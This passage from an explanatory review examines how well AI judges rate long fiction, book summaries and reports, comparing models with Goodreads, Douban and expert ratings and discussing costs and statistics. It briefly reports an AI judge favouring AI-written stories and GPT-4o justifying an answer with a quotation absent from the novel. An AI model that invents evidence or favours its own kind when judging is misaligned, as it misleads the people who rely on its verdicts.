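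The condensed version seems to lose some information about the prose. GPT-4o's score for writing quality had a tau of 0.102 with readers' ratings when it judged every chapter and 0.045 when it judged from the summary and excerpts. The tau for its plot score was similar either way (0.143 and 0.153). The tau for writing quality also fell for DeepSeek-V2.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, but not for two weaker models.

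### Training a judge on readers' reviews

Yang and Jin also trained their own judge, NovelCritique, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 176,000 Goodreads reviews of the 450 books outside the test set. NovelCritique uses the summary-based method, so for each review they gave it the condensed book and trained it to produce the reader's comments on each aspect, an overall assessment and the rating.

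Raw reviews would have taught it the wrong distribution of scores, because people with strong opinions write more of them. About 31% of one-star ratings came with a written review, compared with 17% of three-star ratings. Yang and Jin removed reviews until the mix for each book matched its star ratings. They also adjusted for strict and generous readers:

adjusted rating = (rating − reader's mean) / reader's spread × site's spread + site's mean

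For example, if a strict reader's ratings average 3 stars with a spread of 1, and ratings across the site average 4 with a spread of 0.9, a 4-star rating from that reader counts as 4.9.

NovelCritique reached a tau of 0.277, meaning it put 64% of pairs in the same order as readers did, compared with 57% for GPT-4o reading the same kind of summary. The gain of 0.143 in tau is well outside the range expected from chance. A small model can therefore learn what Goodreads readers reward, which may include a popular genre or premise as well as good writing. *StoryLens* (2026), another project, rewrites stories to suit a reader's preferences and already uses NovelCritique to score the results, although NovelCritique's training reviews were all of published novels.

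### Where the judges went wrong

Scores varied between identical runs, even with the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Yang and Jin blame the length of the prompts, since other researchers had seen less variation with short stories. Averaging five runs reduces the variation but multiplies the cost.

When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 read a whole book at once, they often wrote critiques that would fit almost any novel. Asking them to summarise the book first did not help. When a model instead revised its verdict after each chapter, a favourable verdict on the opening chapters rarely changed even if later ones were bad, and an unfavourable one persisted in the same way.

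The AI judges also overrated weak books. Goodreads readers gave the fantasy romance *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 stars and the thriller *Mind Games* 4.35. GPT-4o gave their plots 3.5 and 4.0, a much smaller gap. NovelCritique gave the plots 3.5 and 4.5 and the characters 3.0 and 4.5, which is closer to the readers' averages. When Yang and Jin told the models to list strengths and weaknesses, the ratings became far too harsh.

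Newer judges are lenient too. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which tests ways of helping AI write long fiction, an AI judge scored 15 complete stories an average of 5.71 points higher than human readers did on a 100-point scale. This does little harm if the judge adds the same amount to every story. The judge ranked two systems, *NarraWorld* and *StructMem*, in the same order as readers did and scored both about six points higher. Its Spearman correlation with readers was 0.55, a measure that usually gives larger numbers than tau. With only 15 stories, the true figure could be from 0.05 to 0.83. The readers differed from one another by 7.5 points on plot and 9 on style.

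Leniency does more harm when it depends on who wrote the story. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people saw little difference between human and AI stories on eleven aspects of creativity, and significantly preferred the AI stories on only two. An AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories, and its scores for the two groups differed significantly on all eleven. On some aspects it gave every AI story the same score, so it could not have ranked them against each other on those aspects.

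### Reviews built on creativity tests

Human reviews of long fiction are scarce, so some researchers have AI judges write the training data. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, did this for 263,911 stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words. Their criteria come from the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of fourteen yes-or-no questions for experts on qualities such as pacing and originality. They turned each question into a 1-to-10 scale and had three AI reviewers answer it separately.

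One reviewer, Qwen3-Next-80B, gave a perfect 10 in 93% of its scores, and Liu and colleagues dropped it. The other two used more of the scale but rarely agreed on a story's quality, with an agreement of 0.206 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Another model then merged their comments into one review. A fifth model checked 700 merged comments against the stories and found that 72.9% made only claims that fit the text, compared with 91.2% and 82.8% for the two reviewers' own comments.

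Liu and colleagues then trained smaller models on these reviews. When models learned to write out the reviewers' reasoning first, they finished only 86% to 91% of their reports, mostly because they got stuck repeating themselves. Models trained on the final reviews alone finished nearly all their reports and matched the training scores more closely. But the data include no human ratings. A model that copied the scores perfectly would reproduce the disagreement between the two AI reviewers, and nobody has checked whether the novels it rated highest would also be readers' favourites.

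### What cheaper summaries did

Yang and Jin repeated the summary-based test with summaries by GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Both judges' tau fell by about a quarter, from 0.134 to 0.101 for GPT-4o and from 0.144 to 0.108 for DeepSeek-V2.5. Yang and Jin describe this as no significant decline, and 150 books are too few to rule out chance, but GPT-4o's tau for characters fell by almost half, from 0.178 to 0.092. A separate summary of every chapter raised the overall tau slightly, to 0.149 for GPT-4o and 0.151 for DeepSeek-V2.5.

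The saving was also smaller than they report. They put GPT-4o mini at about 0.03% of GPT-4o's price, which looks like a slip for 3%. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) lists the smaller model at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $5 and $15 at the time, so mini was 33 times cheaper for input and 25 times cheaper for output (Willison, 2024).

At those prices, condensing the thirty-chapter novel above would have cost $1.80 with GPT-4o and 6 cents with GPT-4o mini. Today it would cost 5 cents with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model on OpenAI's list, and $4.80 with GPT-6 Astra. The difference might matter to a developer condensing thousands of novels for training. Someone choosing between two manuscripts has no reason to risk the loss in accuracy from a cheaper model, because even the expensive summary costs little compared with $128 for one person to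 read one book.

### How well one reader predicts the average

A single human reader may not order more than 58% of pairs correctly either. Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) analysed 566,121 Goodreads ratings by 67,012 people in *Are some books better than others?* Differences between books explained only 3.5% of the variation in ratings, while differences between readers, some of whom give everything five stars, explained 30.3%. Among readers who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, differences between books explained 7.7%.

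A rough calculation turns these shares into tau. If ρ is the books' share of the variation, the correlation between one rating and the book's long-run average is √ρ, and for bell-shaped data

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(√ρ)

This gives a tau of 0.12 for an ordinary reader and 0.18 for a practised reviewer. Tau is slightly higher when the same reader has rated both books, because their general strictness or generosity affects both ratings equally and cancels out. For an ordinary reader, removing the 30.3% of variance that comes from these differences between readers raises ρ from 0.035 to 0.051 and tau to 0.14, which means the reader puts 57% of pairs in the same order as the average does. For practised reviewers the figure is 60%.

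Averaging the ratings of k readers raises the books' share of the variance from ρ to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). By this formula, GPT-4o judging chapter by chapter was worth about one reader and NovelCritique about four. NovelCritique's figure is close to that in Amin and colleagues' study of toxic comments, where a model's estimate was worth three to five people. To get 75% of pairs right, a developer would need about 19 ordinary readers or 10 practised reviewers, each reading both books. At $260 for each reader's comparison, the ordinary readers would cost about $4,900.

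The comparison makes the AI judges look better than they should in two ways. Yang and Jin chose test books with a wide range of scores, which makes the order easier for both people and models to guess. Goodreads also doesn't check that people have read the books they rate, so a careful paid reader should predict the average better than a typical Goodreads user. To see how much careless ratings mattered, Rosenbusch and Korthals also measured how positive 58,199 written reviews were, and the books' share was still only 4.1%.

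Readers' comments vary as much as their star ratings. Rosenbusch and Korthals found that whether a review mentions boredom, confusion or the author's style depends more on the reviewer than on the book. An AI critique that leaves out one reader's main complaint may therefore still match what another reader thought.

### What an average rating measures

Goodreads averages come from people who chose to read the book. The fifth volume of a series, for example, is rated mostly by people who liked the earlier ones. Readers of some genres may also rate more generously than readers of others. Knowing a book's genre and premise can therefore help a judge predict its rating, but LongStoryEval doesn't test how well a judge would do with only that information.

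Published novels are also fairly similar in quality, because agents and editors have already rejected the weakest. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) found that 4,680 of its 9,067 novels averaged above 3.8 stars out of five on Goodreads. Yang and Jin suspect that writing and world-building had little influence on ratings in their data because most of the books do both about equally well. Drafts by AI models probably differ more, which would make them easier to rank. For example, Chiang and Lee's two stronger judges gave human-written stories higher average ratings than GPT-2's on every question.

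The reference judgement would also depend on the readers' backgrounds, as it did when trained and general readers judged literary excerpts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found the same divide when the AI worked from prompts, with expert judges preferring the human writers 82.7% of the time. The divide closed when the AI was trained on an author's complete works, and the experts then preferred the AI 62% of the time. An AI judge trained on Goodreads reviews reflects the taste of general readers, so a literary publisher would have reason to want a different judge.

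### Newer judges and Chinese novels

LongStoryEval's general judges date from 2024. A follow-up, *ChangJuan* (Yang, Wang and Jin, 2026), tested newer judges on Chinese fiction. It collected 300 novels averaging 292,000 tokens, with ratings from Douban, China's largest book review site, and used 90 published in the previous two years for testing.

They also improved the summary-based method. A model writes a detailed summary of each section of up to 8,192 tokens, then compresses these into one summary of about 4,096 tokens. It also picks three passages, from the beginning, middle and end of the book, as samples of the writing. They prompt the judge to give more weight to whatever matters most in the book's genre, such as plot in a mystery.

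| Judge | Tau with Douban ratings | Pairs in readers' order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.456 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.417 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.401 | 70% |
| CLEM (8 billion parameters, trained on reviews) | 0.341 | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.298 | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B (CLEM's starting point) | 0.248 | 62% |

Little of the improvement comes from the newer model. GPT-4o, which reached a tau of 0.134 on English novels from summaries, reached 0.401 here, and GPT-5 scored only 0.055 higher. Most of the gain must come from the books, the raters or the method. The method accounts for some of it, since GPT-5's tau fell to 0.403 without the instruction about genre and to 0.441 with randomly chosen passages. Judging chapter by chapter gave GPT-5 0.437, so once again, reading every chapter five times brought no clear benefit over one good summary.

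The advantage of a trained judge over GPT-4o also disappeared on Chinese novels. NovelCritique had easily beaten GPT-4o on English novels, which led the 2026 survey to suggest that training on reviews may matter more than model size. CLEM, which Yang and colleagues trained on reviews of the other 210 Chinese novels, did better than its base model but worse than GPT-4o. However, it was trained on only about 12,000 constructed reviews, compared with 176,000 real ones for NovelCritique.

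Yang and colleagues ran the check that LongStoryEval lacked. To see whether the models already knew the books, they gave them only the title and premise. GPT-5 reached a tau of 0.209 and DeepSeek-Chat 0.246, and they concluded that any such problem was minor. But this also means that DeepSeek-Chat got more than half of its tau without any of the novel's text. That share of its score isn't a judgement of the writing, whether the model had seen discussion of the books or had learned which premises and authors readers like. If English premises are as informative, much of NovelCritique's 0.277 may also come from them.

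Neither experiment shows whether a current model can judge a novel in one pass. Yang and colleagues called this "the ultimate goal" but left it for later work because models still struggled to understand such long texts. Context windows can now hold most novels, which mostly removes the limit that kept GPT-4o to the shorter books, but neither experiment shows that this would improve the verdicts.

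Some newer work uses an easier test than LongStoryEval, which requires judges to predict ratings that readers gave independently. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini judged AI-written stories of 20 and 100 pages. The researchers then reviewed a sample of the verdicts and mostly agreed with them. This test is easier because a person who reads a sensible argument for a score of 7 may accept it, but might equally have accepted an argument for 6.

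### Comparing two novels in practice

LongStoryEval and *ChangJuan* both score each book separately. Someone with two novels usually wants to know which is better, and could either compare their separate scores or show both novels to the judge at once. Yang and Jin expect direct comparisons to be steadier than scores but did not run any, and the two methods often disagree on short texts. The percentages above are therefore only a rough guide to how well a judge would compare two novels directly.

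A direct comparison needs both texts in one prompt, which takes about 240,000 tokens for two average novels. The developer should run the comparison in both orders, because a judge may favour a text because of its position. In *POLARIS* (2026), a project that trains small models to write long stories, swapping the order left one AI judge's verdict unchanged in only 31% of closely matched pairs, compared with 87% of the pairs it had scored furthest apart. Running each order several times also shows how much the verdict varies by chance.

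Suppose the judge compares novels A and B ten times, five in each order. If A wins all five when it comes first and four of five when it comes second, the judge consistently prefers A. If A wins all five when it comes first but only one when it comes second, A leads six to four, but nine of the ten verdicts went to whichever novel came first, so the developer should call it a tie. With Claude Fable 5.2 and stored prompts, the ten comparisons cost about $9.50, since the developer has to store the pair once in each order.

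If the two novels are too long for the judge to read together, it can compare condensed versions. The same model should condense both to the same length, so that neither book gains from a fuller summary. Any passages the judge reads should come from the same parts of each book. If a person wrote one novel and an AI wrote the other, and the judge consistently prefers the AI's, the cause could be the leaning towards AI prose described above. The developer can check for this by running the same judge on pairs of human and AI stories that people have already compared.

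When an AI judge gives a tie or a suspicious verdict, a developer has reason to pay human readers. One extra reader adds little evidence, since a single reader agrees with the average on only 57% of pairs. Ten practised reviewers would cost about $2,600 and should get about three-quarters of pairs right, roughly the same as GPT-5 on Chinese novels. The money is better spent on pairs where the AI judge gives no stable answer, plus a random few of the others to measure the judge's errors.

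## Tests of whether AI judges catch errors about a book

Researchers have tested whether AI judges catch factual errors about a book, such as a summary that says the wrong sister got married. These tests have correct answers, whereas readers can reasonably disagree about whether a novel is good. The results also matter for judgements of quality, because a judge that loses track of who married whom is unlikely to assess the plot well.

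### A score for book summaries

The best documented saving comes from an AI judge of book summaries. For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) bought 100 books, averaging 190,000 tokens, that had been published within the previous year, so models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them in training. GPT-4 could take in only 8,000 tokens at the time, so it summarised each book in pieces, once by merging summaries of the pieces and once by updating a running summary.

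Four experienced proofreaders then read the 200 summaries without the books. They highlighted every passage that confused them and wrote a question about it, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" The work took 100 hours and cost $3,000, or about half an hour and $15 per summary. Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,193 highlighted passages into eight types of error. The most common were the three types of omission, where a summary mentioned a person, event or decision without explaining who, what or why. The other five types were sudden jumps in time or viewpoint, details that didn't matter to the plot, language errors, contradictions and repetition.

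Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 look for the same errors, one sentence at a time. The prompt contained definitions of the eight types, two summaries with worked examples, and the summary to be judged. The score is the share of sentences in which GPT-4 found no error, so a 40-sentence summary scores 90% if GPT-4 finds errors in four sentences. When they asked about the whole summary at once, GPT-4 raised too many trivial questions and agreed less with people.

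To check GPT-4's judgments, the proofreaders looked at highlighted passages in summaries they had not worked on and said whether each was really confusing. They agreed with 79.7% of the highlights made by people and 78.2% of those made by GPT-4. Average scores were also close. Merged summaries scored 90.8 when GPT-4 looked for errors and 89.4 when people did, while running summaries scored 82.4 with GPT-4 and 82.1 with people.

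Chang and colleagues used the judge to compare several models and settings. They estimate that it saved $15,000 and 500 hours of human work, equivalent to evaluating about 1,000 summaries at the proofreaders' rate. Model fees for the wider study came to $10,000, but some of that would have been spent even with human evaluation, because a model still had to write the summaries. The net saving was therefore between $5,000 and $15,000, though the 500 hours probably mattered more.

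### What the score leaves out

This saving has little to do with the time it takes to read a book. Neither GPT-4 nor the proofreaders read the books, and a summary takes half an hour to check whether the book has 200 pages or 2,000. Without the book, the judge also can't tell whether the summary is true. In summaries of Janika Oza's novel *A History of Burning*, Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of a character called Hari, while GPT-4 gave his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. A careful judge could catch GPT-4's mistake because the summary contradicts itself, but it would need the book to catch Claude 2's.

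Omissions can go unpenalized in the same way, because a summary that never mentions a character contains no sentence that raises the question of who that character is. When Claude 2 read 88,000 tokens at a time, it tended to drop material from the beginning and middle of books, and in *A History of Burning* it left out the story of the family's first generation. Yet this version of Claude 2 scored between 90 and 91 on average, among the highest results in the study.

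The score also did not track which summaries people preferred. The proofreaders compared 100 pairs and preferred the merged summary overall in 54% of them and the running summary in 44%, although the merged summaries scored about eight points higher. On level of detail, they chose the running summary 83% of the time. Optimising for the score would risk losing detail that many readers want.

### Precision and missed errors

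The 78.2% figure is precision, the share of flagged errors that are real. It does not measure recall, the share of real errors that the judge flags. If a summary contains 20 errors and the judge flags five passages, four of them correctly, the judge's precision is 80% and its recall is 20%. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the errors, and Chang and colleagues could not afford to have several people search each summary.

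Missed errors distort a comparison between two systems when one system's errors are harder to notice. For example, a summary can read smoothly but leave out a whole generation.

*FACTWASH* (2026) shows how far precision and recall can differ, even on short texts. It examines notes that AI systems write for later use, which can record hearsay as fact. A person flagged 20 real notes that would mislead a later reader. An AI judge with the same instructions had near-perfect precision but missed 14 of the 20, and a larger model narrowed the gap without closing it. The judge explained that the notes it passed kept the "core fact". A judge of book summaries could make the same mistake by passing a summary that states that the narrator killed his brother when the novel offers only a jealous neighbour's word for it.

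### Checking claims against the whole book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error in *FABLES*, using judges who could see the book. To avoid paying people to read, they hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, and bought 26 of those novels, which averaged 121,000 tokens. Five AI systems summarised each novel, and GPT-4 broke the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled the claims about the books they had read as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the text.

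Readers earned $200 per book, or $40 per summary, for a total of $5,200. The work took about 11 hours per book, nearly twice as long as reading a novel of that length. People who already know a book don't have to spend time reading it, but checking roughly 120 claims about it is still slow.

Readers rated about 90% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries as faithful, compared with about 70% for the weakest system, Mixtral. Half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one summary said that a character was under pressure to join the family business, but in the book his father pays bribes to get him his dream job.

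Kim and colleagues then gave AI judges 723 of the claims, from seven of the shorter books. The readers had marked 654 of these as faithful and 69 as unfaithful. The results are F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which range from 0 to 1.

| Judge and evidence | F1 on faithful claims | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no text | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, passages found by keyword search | 0.779 | 0.249 |
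| GPT-4 Turbo, the readers' quotations | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, entire book | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Opus, entire book | 0.955 | 0.582 |

The scores in the faithful column are less impressive than they look, because nine in ten claims were faithful and a judge that called every claim faithful would score 0.950. The unfaithful column is a better test of whether a judge catches errors, since a judge that flagged every claim would score only 0.174 on it.

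From Claude 3 Opus's two scores and the number of claims of each kind, we can calculate that it caught about 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 31 faithful ones, which gives a precision of 57% and a recall of 59%. A developer who used it to clean up summaries would have removed about three true statements for every four false ones and left about 28 false ones in place.

Agreement figures mean little unless the reader knows how common the errors are. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tests how well models recall and represent whole novels. Its automated pipeline agrees with experts more than 90% of the time, a better result than crowd workers achieved, and costs 25 times less. But a judge that approved all 723 of Kim and colleagues' claims would also have agreed with the readers 90% of the time, without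 catching any errors.

Kim and colleagues limited their test to seven books because of the cost of giving a judge the whole book for every claim. That cost has since fallen a great deal. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, storing a 120,000-token novel and checking 120 claims against it one at a time would cost about $6, compared with the $200 a reader earned.

### Paired true and false claims

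*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test called NoCha. Readers of recent novels wrote pairs of statements on the same point, one true and one false, and a model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. Guessing would get 25% of pairs right. In an example on NoCha's website, from the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*, an expert tries to work out what kind of portal a key opens. In the true statement she fails, and in the false one she succeeds. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

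The test has 1,001 pairs on 67 novels, 63 of them new. The novels average 127,000 tokens. Making the test cost only $3,330 because the writers had already read the books. Paying people $20 an hour to read all 67 would have cost about $8,500. Running the commercial models on the test cost about $8,000.

GPT-4o did best in 2024, labelling both statements correctly in 55.8% of pairs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (49.4%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (48.1%). Every open model scored below 25%. Karpinska and colleagues compare these figures with a human accuracy of 97.4%, but the human figure comes from a second group of readers who labelled single statements. GPT-4o labelled about 77% of single statements correctly, so the like-for-like gap is about 20 points.

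Several of the models also leaned towards one answer. GPT-4 Turbo leaned towards "false", labelling 79% of the false statements correctly but only 57% of the true ones. Claude 3 Opus leaned towards "true", with 65% of the false statements correct and 82% of the true ones. A judge that leans towards "false" will probably report mistakes that aren't there when it reviews a novel's plot.

The commercial models' results also varied by genre, averaging 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction, and 38.8% on fantasy and science fiction, where the text has to establish how its world works. An AI judge comparing a fantasy novel with a historical one may therefore understand the fantasy novel less well, which could bias its verdict in a way that rewording the criteria would not fix.

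The models sometimes labelled a statement correctly but gave faulty reasons. Three members of the research team checked the models' explanations for books they had read themselves. Explanations for correct labels contained errors in 17% of cases for Claude 3 Opus, 22% for GPT-4o and 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, GPT-4o supported a correct label with a quotation that appears nowhere in the novel. This makes human approval of an AI verdict less reliable when the person relies on the AI's explanation.

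### How accuracy changes as the text grows

NoCha included four collections of short stories, which allowed a direct test of the effect of length. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on the same statements about a single story, giving them either that story (about 21,000 tokens) or the entire collection (about 129,000). Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell by as much as 44.5 percentage points with the longer text, while the Gemini models' accuracy changed little.

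Models have since become much better at finding things in long texts. In one standard test, a model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long input. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million, and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million. Six months later, OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra between 512,000 and a million tokens, and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000. Two average novels fit easily within 512,000 tokens.

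Older and smaller models remain a poor choice for long texts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every one was less accurate on the longer input. Three Llama models lost more than 25 points. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of invented answers rose from 42% to 54%.

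Tests that require combining information have stayed difficult for longer than tests of search. *Oolong* (2025) joins many small items into a long document and asks questions about the whole, so a model has to classify the items and then add up the results. The leading models of 2025 did poorly on it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) described RULER, the standard search test, as largely saturated for leading models, but not *Oolong*.

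GraphWalks, a test that gives a model a long list of links between points, shows the same difference within one model. According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on a million tokens when it had to find every point that links to a given one. It scored 79.4 on a million tokens and 91.1 on 256,000 when it had to follow links outward from a starting point, so that each step depended on the last.

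Text length is also only part of the difficulty. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 often did well on 128,000 tokens or more, but their performance collapsed when the researchers made the questions harder.

*LongNovel* (2026) is the recent test closest to *FABLES*. A judge must decide whether a summary of a long stretch of a novel contains factual errors. AI models wrote some of the faulty summaries, and other models produced the rest by inserting errors into human summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on sound summaries and on faulty ones, so guessing scores 50%.

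| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

The paper describes a downward trend with length, but the best judge shows none. The longest setting had only 100 summaries, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 there runs from 65% to 82%, so its apparent drop may be chance. Training on examples of at most about 32,000 tokens raised the small Qwen model's score at 100,000 tokens by 28 points. A vote among three judges was no better than DeepSeek-V4-flash alone.

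When errors are rare, most of the warnings from a judge with 83% accuracy can be wrong. Half of *LongNovel*'s summaries are faulty, but suppose a developer has 1,000 summaries, of which 100 are faulty, and the judge is right 83% of the time on both faulty and sound summaries. It would catch 83 faulty summaries but also flag 153 sound ones, so only 35% of its warnings would be correct. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer current, and today's best judges may well do better, but their warnings will also be less reliable when errors are rarer.

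### Why scattered evidence is harder

Searching for a passage is relatively easy because the question usually shares words or ideas with it, one match is enough, and the searcher can tell from the passage that the search is over. Many statements about a novel offer none of these advantages. Karpinska and colleagues had readers sort 121 of NoCha's pairs of true and false claims by the evidence needed to judge them. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of the pairs, 40% needed a longer passage, and 48% depended on the whole book. The commercial models got 59.8% of the first group right, 47.6% of the second and 41.6% of the third.

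NoCha includes the statement that a young woman in *How to Solve Your Own Murder* was pregnant with John's child. Chapters set in 1966 leave two possible fathers, but late in the book John tells Annie, the baby's daughter, that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro accurately reported the uncertainty in those early chapters but wrongly called the statement false. It needed to connect John's conversation with Annie to the earlier pregnancy, since neither passage gives the answer alone.

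Small failures also add up when a judgement depends on many passages. If a model takes proper account of each relevant passage 98% of the time, and its failures are independent, it gets all of ten passages right 82% of the time and all of thirty right 55% of the time. This is simplified, because many judgements are still correct when the model misses a scene or two, but it explains how a model can be nearly perfect at search and still be unreliable when judging a whole book.

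Much of the difficulty is finding the passages that matter. *Narrative World Model* (2026) asked 176 questions about long fiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175 of them (99%) correctly when it was given the right chapters. It got only 17.6% when the passages were chosen by ordinary retrieval, which looks for text similar to the question. It got 84% with the project's own system, which uses a map of the story to choose passages.

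A model with a context window of over a million tokens doesn't need passages chosen in advance, but it still has to pick out the relevant ones as it reads (*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, 2026). In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on very long documents, the best system that searched for evidence beat both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reading in one pass. But search can hurt when it misses a page that matters. *SCOUT* (2026) warns that near-perfect search scores make long texts look like a solved problem, although models still struggle with information that is implicit or spread out.

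*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge if an invented episode from a character's earlier life is consistent with the novel. Models wrote 795 such episodes for characters in 13 novels, and people who knew the books well labelled each one as consistent or not. In one episode, the priest Faria from *The Count of Monte Cristo* secretly studies an Indian medical text and becomes an expert on poisons. No sentence in the novel rules this out, but Faria never shows such knowledge, even when it would matter. In 88% of cases the evidence came from several parts of the book. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 out of 100, and people scored 81.7 on a subset.

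That gap is weaker evidence about reading than it seems. Gemini scored 65.1 from its memory of these well-known novels, without the text, and 60.7 when given forty retrieved passages. Yu and colleagues also report that models have largely solved the public part of NoCha. But Karpinska and colleagues kept the recent novels private and published only pairs about out-of-copyright classics, which models know from training, so success on the public pairs is little evidence of how a model would do on a new manuscript.

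Models also leave out more as texts get longer. *Gavel* (2026) checked summaries of legal cases against lists of the facts they should contain. Between cases of 32,000 tokens and cases of 512,000, the share of required facts that Gemini 2.5 Pro included fell from 63.6% to 47.9%. The precision of what it included rose slightly, from 63.4% to 68.1%, so a person who checked only the statements in the summaries would have seen no decline.

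### Judging plot and character

Judgements of plot and character depend on scattered evidence more than almost any other claim about a book. One of Kim and colleagues' readers could tell at once that a novel grapples with the scars of colonialism but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Another said that the proper citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book. GPT-4 Turbo also judged claims less accurately from the readers' quotations than from the full text.

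*LongNovel*'s error analysis found that newer judges, too, often failed to connect a series of specific actions or conversations with a correct abstract summary of them. Judging character constantly requires this kind of connection. To decide whether a heroine's final act of courage is believable, for example, a judge has to recognize that a dozen small scenes prepared for it, even though none of them mentions courage. The models also mistook rewording for error, and sometimes "corrected" a sentence by repeating it unchanged.

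Plot holes are hard to catch because the two passages that contradict each other may be hundreds of pages apart. A thirty-chapter novel has 435 pairs of chapters. A judge needs to find only one contradictory pair to report a hole, but it has to rule out contradictions in all of them to say that the plot is sound. A judge's praise for a consistent plot is therefore weaker evidence than a specific complaint.

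If an AI judge worked from a summary of a book, any plot hole it reports needs checking against the book itself. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) found in *Finding Flawed Fictions* that plot holes were detected at least 50% more often in AI summaries of stories than in the human-written originals, and at least twice as often in AI-written stories. So a judge that reads a condensed novel, or reads each chapter with a summary of the earlier ones, may report a plot hole that the summary introduced.

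Developers can reduce these problems by requiring the judge to quote the book for every criticism. Software can confirm in a fraction of a second that the quoted words are in the book, which would have exposed GPT-4o's invented passage, and a person can then read the few pages around each quotation. This improves precision with little effort, but it doesn't improve recall because it doesn't find errors the judge missed.

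A developer can measure a judge's recall, the share of errors it catches, without hiring anyone to read a novel. The developer plants errors in a copy of the text, such as a dead character attending a wedding, and counts how many the judge reports. Ahuja and colleagues built their test by inserting plot holes into human-written stories and having people filter the results. A judge probably misses a larger share of real errors than of planted ones, because planted errors tend to be more blatant.

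The test also needs enough errors to be informative. In *Beyond Linear Context* (2026), a small model's accuracy on thirty novels ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 53%. The paper treats this as a difference between books, but the model answered only about eight questions per novel, so chance alone gives a standard error of about 18 points. A hundred planted errors would reduce that to five points.

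## Expert ratings of reports, surveys and legal texts

To test whether an AI judge can tell a good report from a mediocre one, researchers have experts rate the same documents. Planted errors only test whether the judge notices mistakes. Research reports, literature surveys and legal texts suit this test better than novels in one respect, because their raters work from written criteria and the Goodreads readers who rate novels don't.

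### LongJudgeBench

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of this kind. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets into 1,944 judging tasks. The texts average 9,250 tokens, or about 7,000 words, whereas earlier tests of AI judges mostly used answers of under 500 tokens.

| Dataset | Texts | Mean tokens | Reference judgement |
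|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 Chinese reports by AI research agents | 18,013 | three experts' scores |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 Chinese and English reports by AI | 10,131 | two annotators' scores |
| SurGE | 164 computer science surveys, four per topic | 28,758 | two experts' rankings |
| WritingPreferenceBench | creative writing, in pairs | 3,509 | professional evaluators' preferences |
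| VerifyBench | 316 worked solutions to problems | 3,053 | whether the final answer is correct |
| MA | 120 clinical reviews, in pairs | 4,764 | eight graduate students' preferences |

The human raters probably read different amounts of the documents they judged. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for the RealDeepResearch ratings, which is at most $1.77 per rating, with two people rating each report. A report would take about half an hour to read in full, so some annotators may have skimmed. The students who compared the clinical reviews earned about 100 yuan an hour and 58,000 yuan in all. If all of that paid for the 90 comparisons, each student had about 48 minutes per comparison, which is enough to read both reviews.

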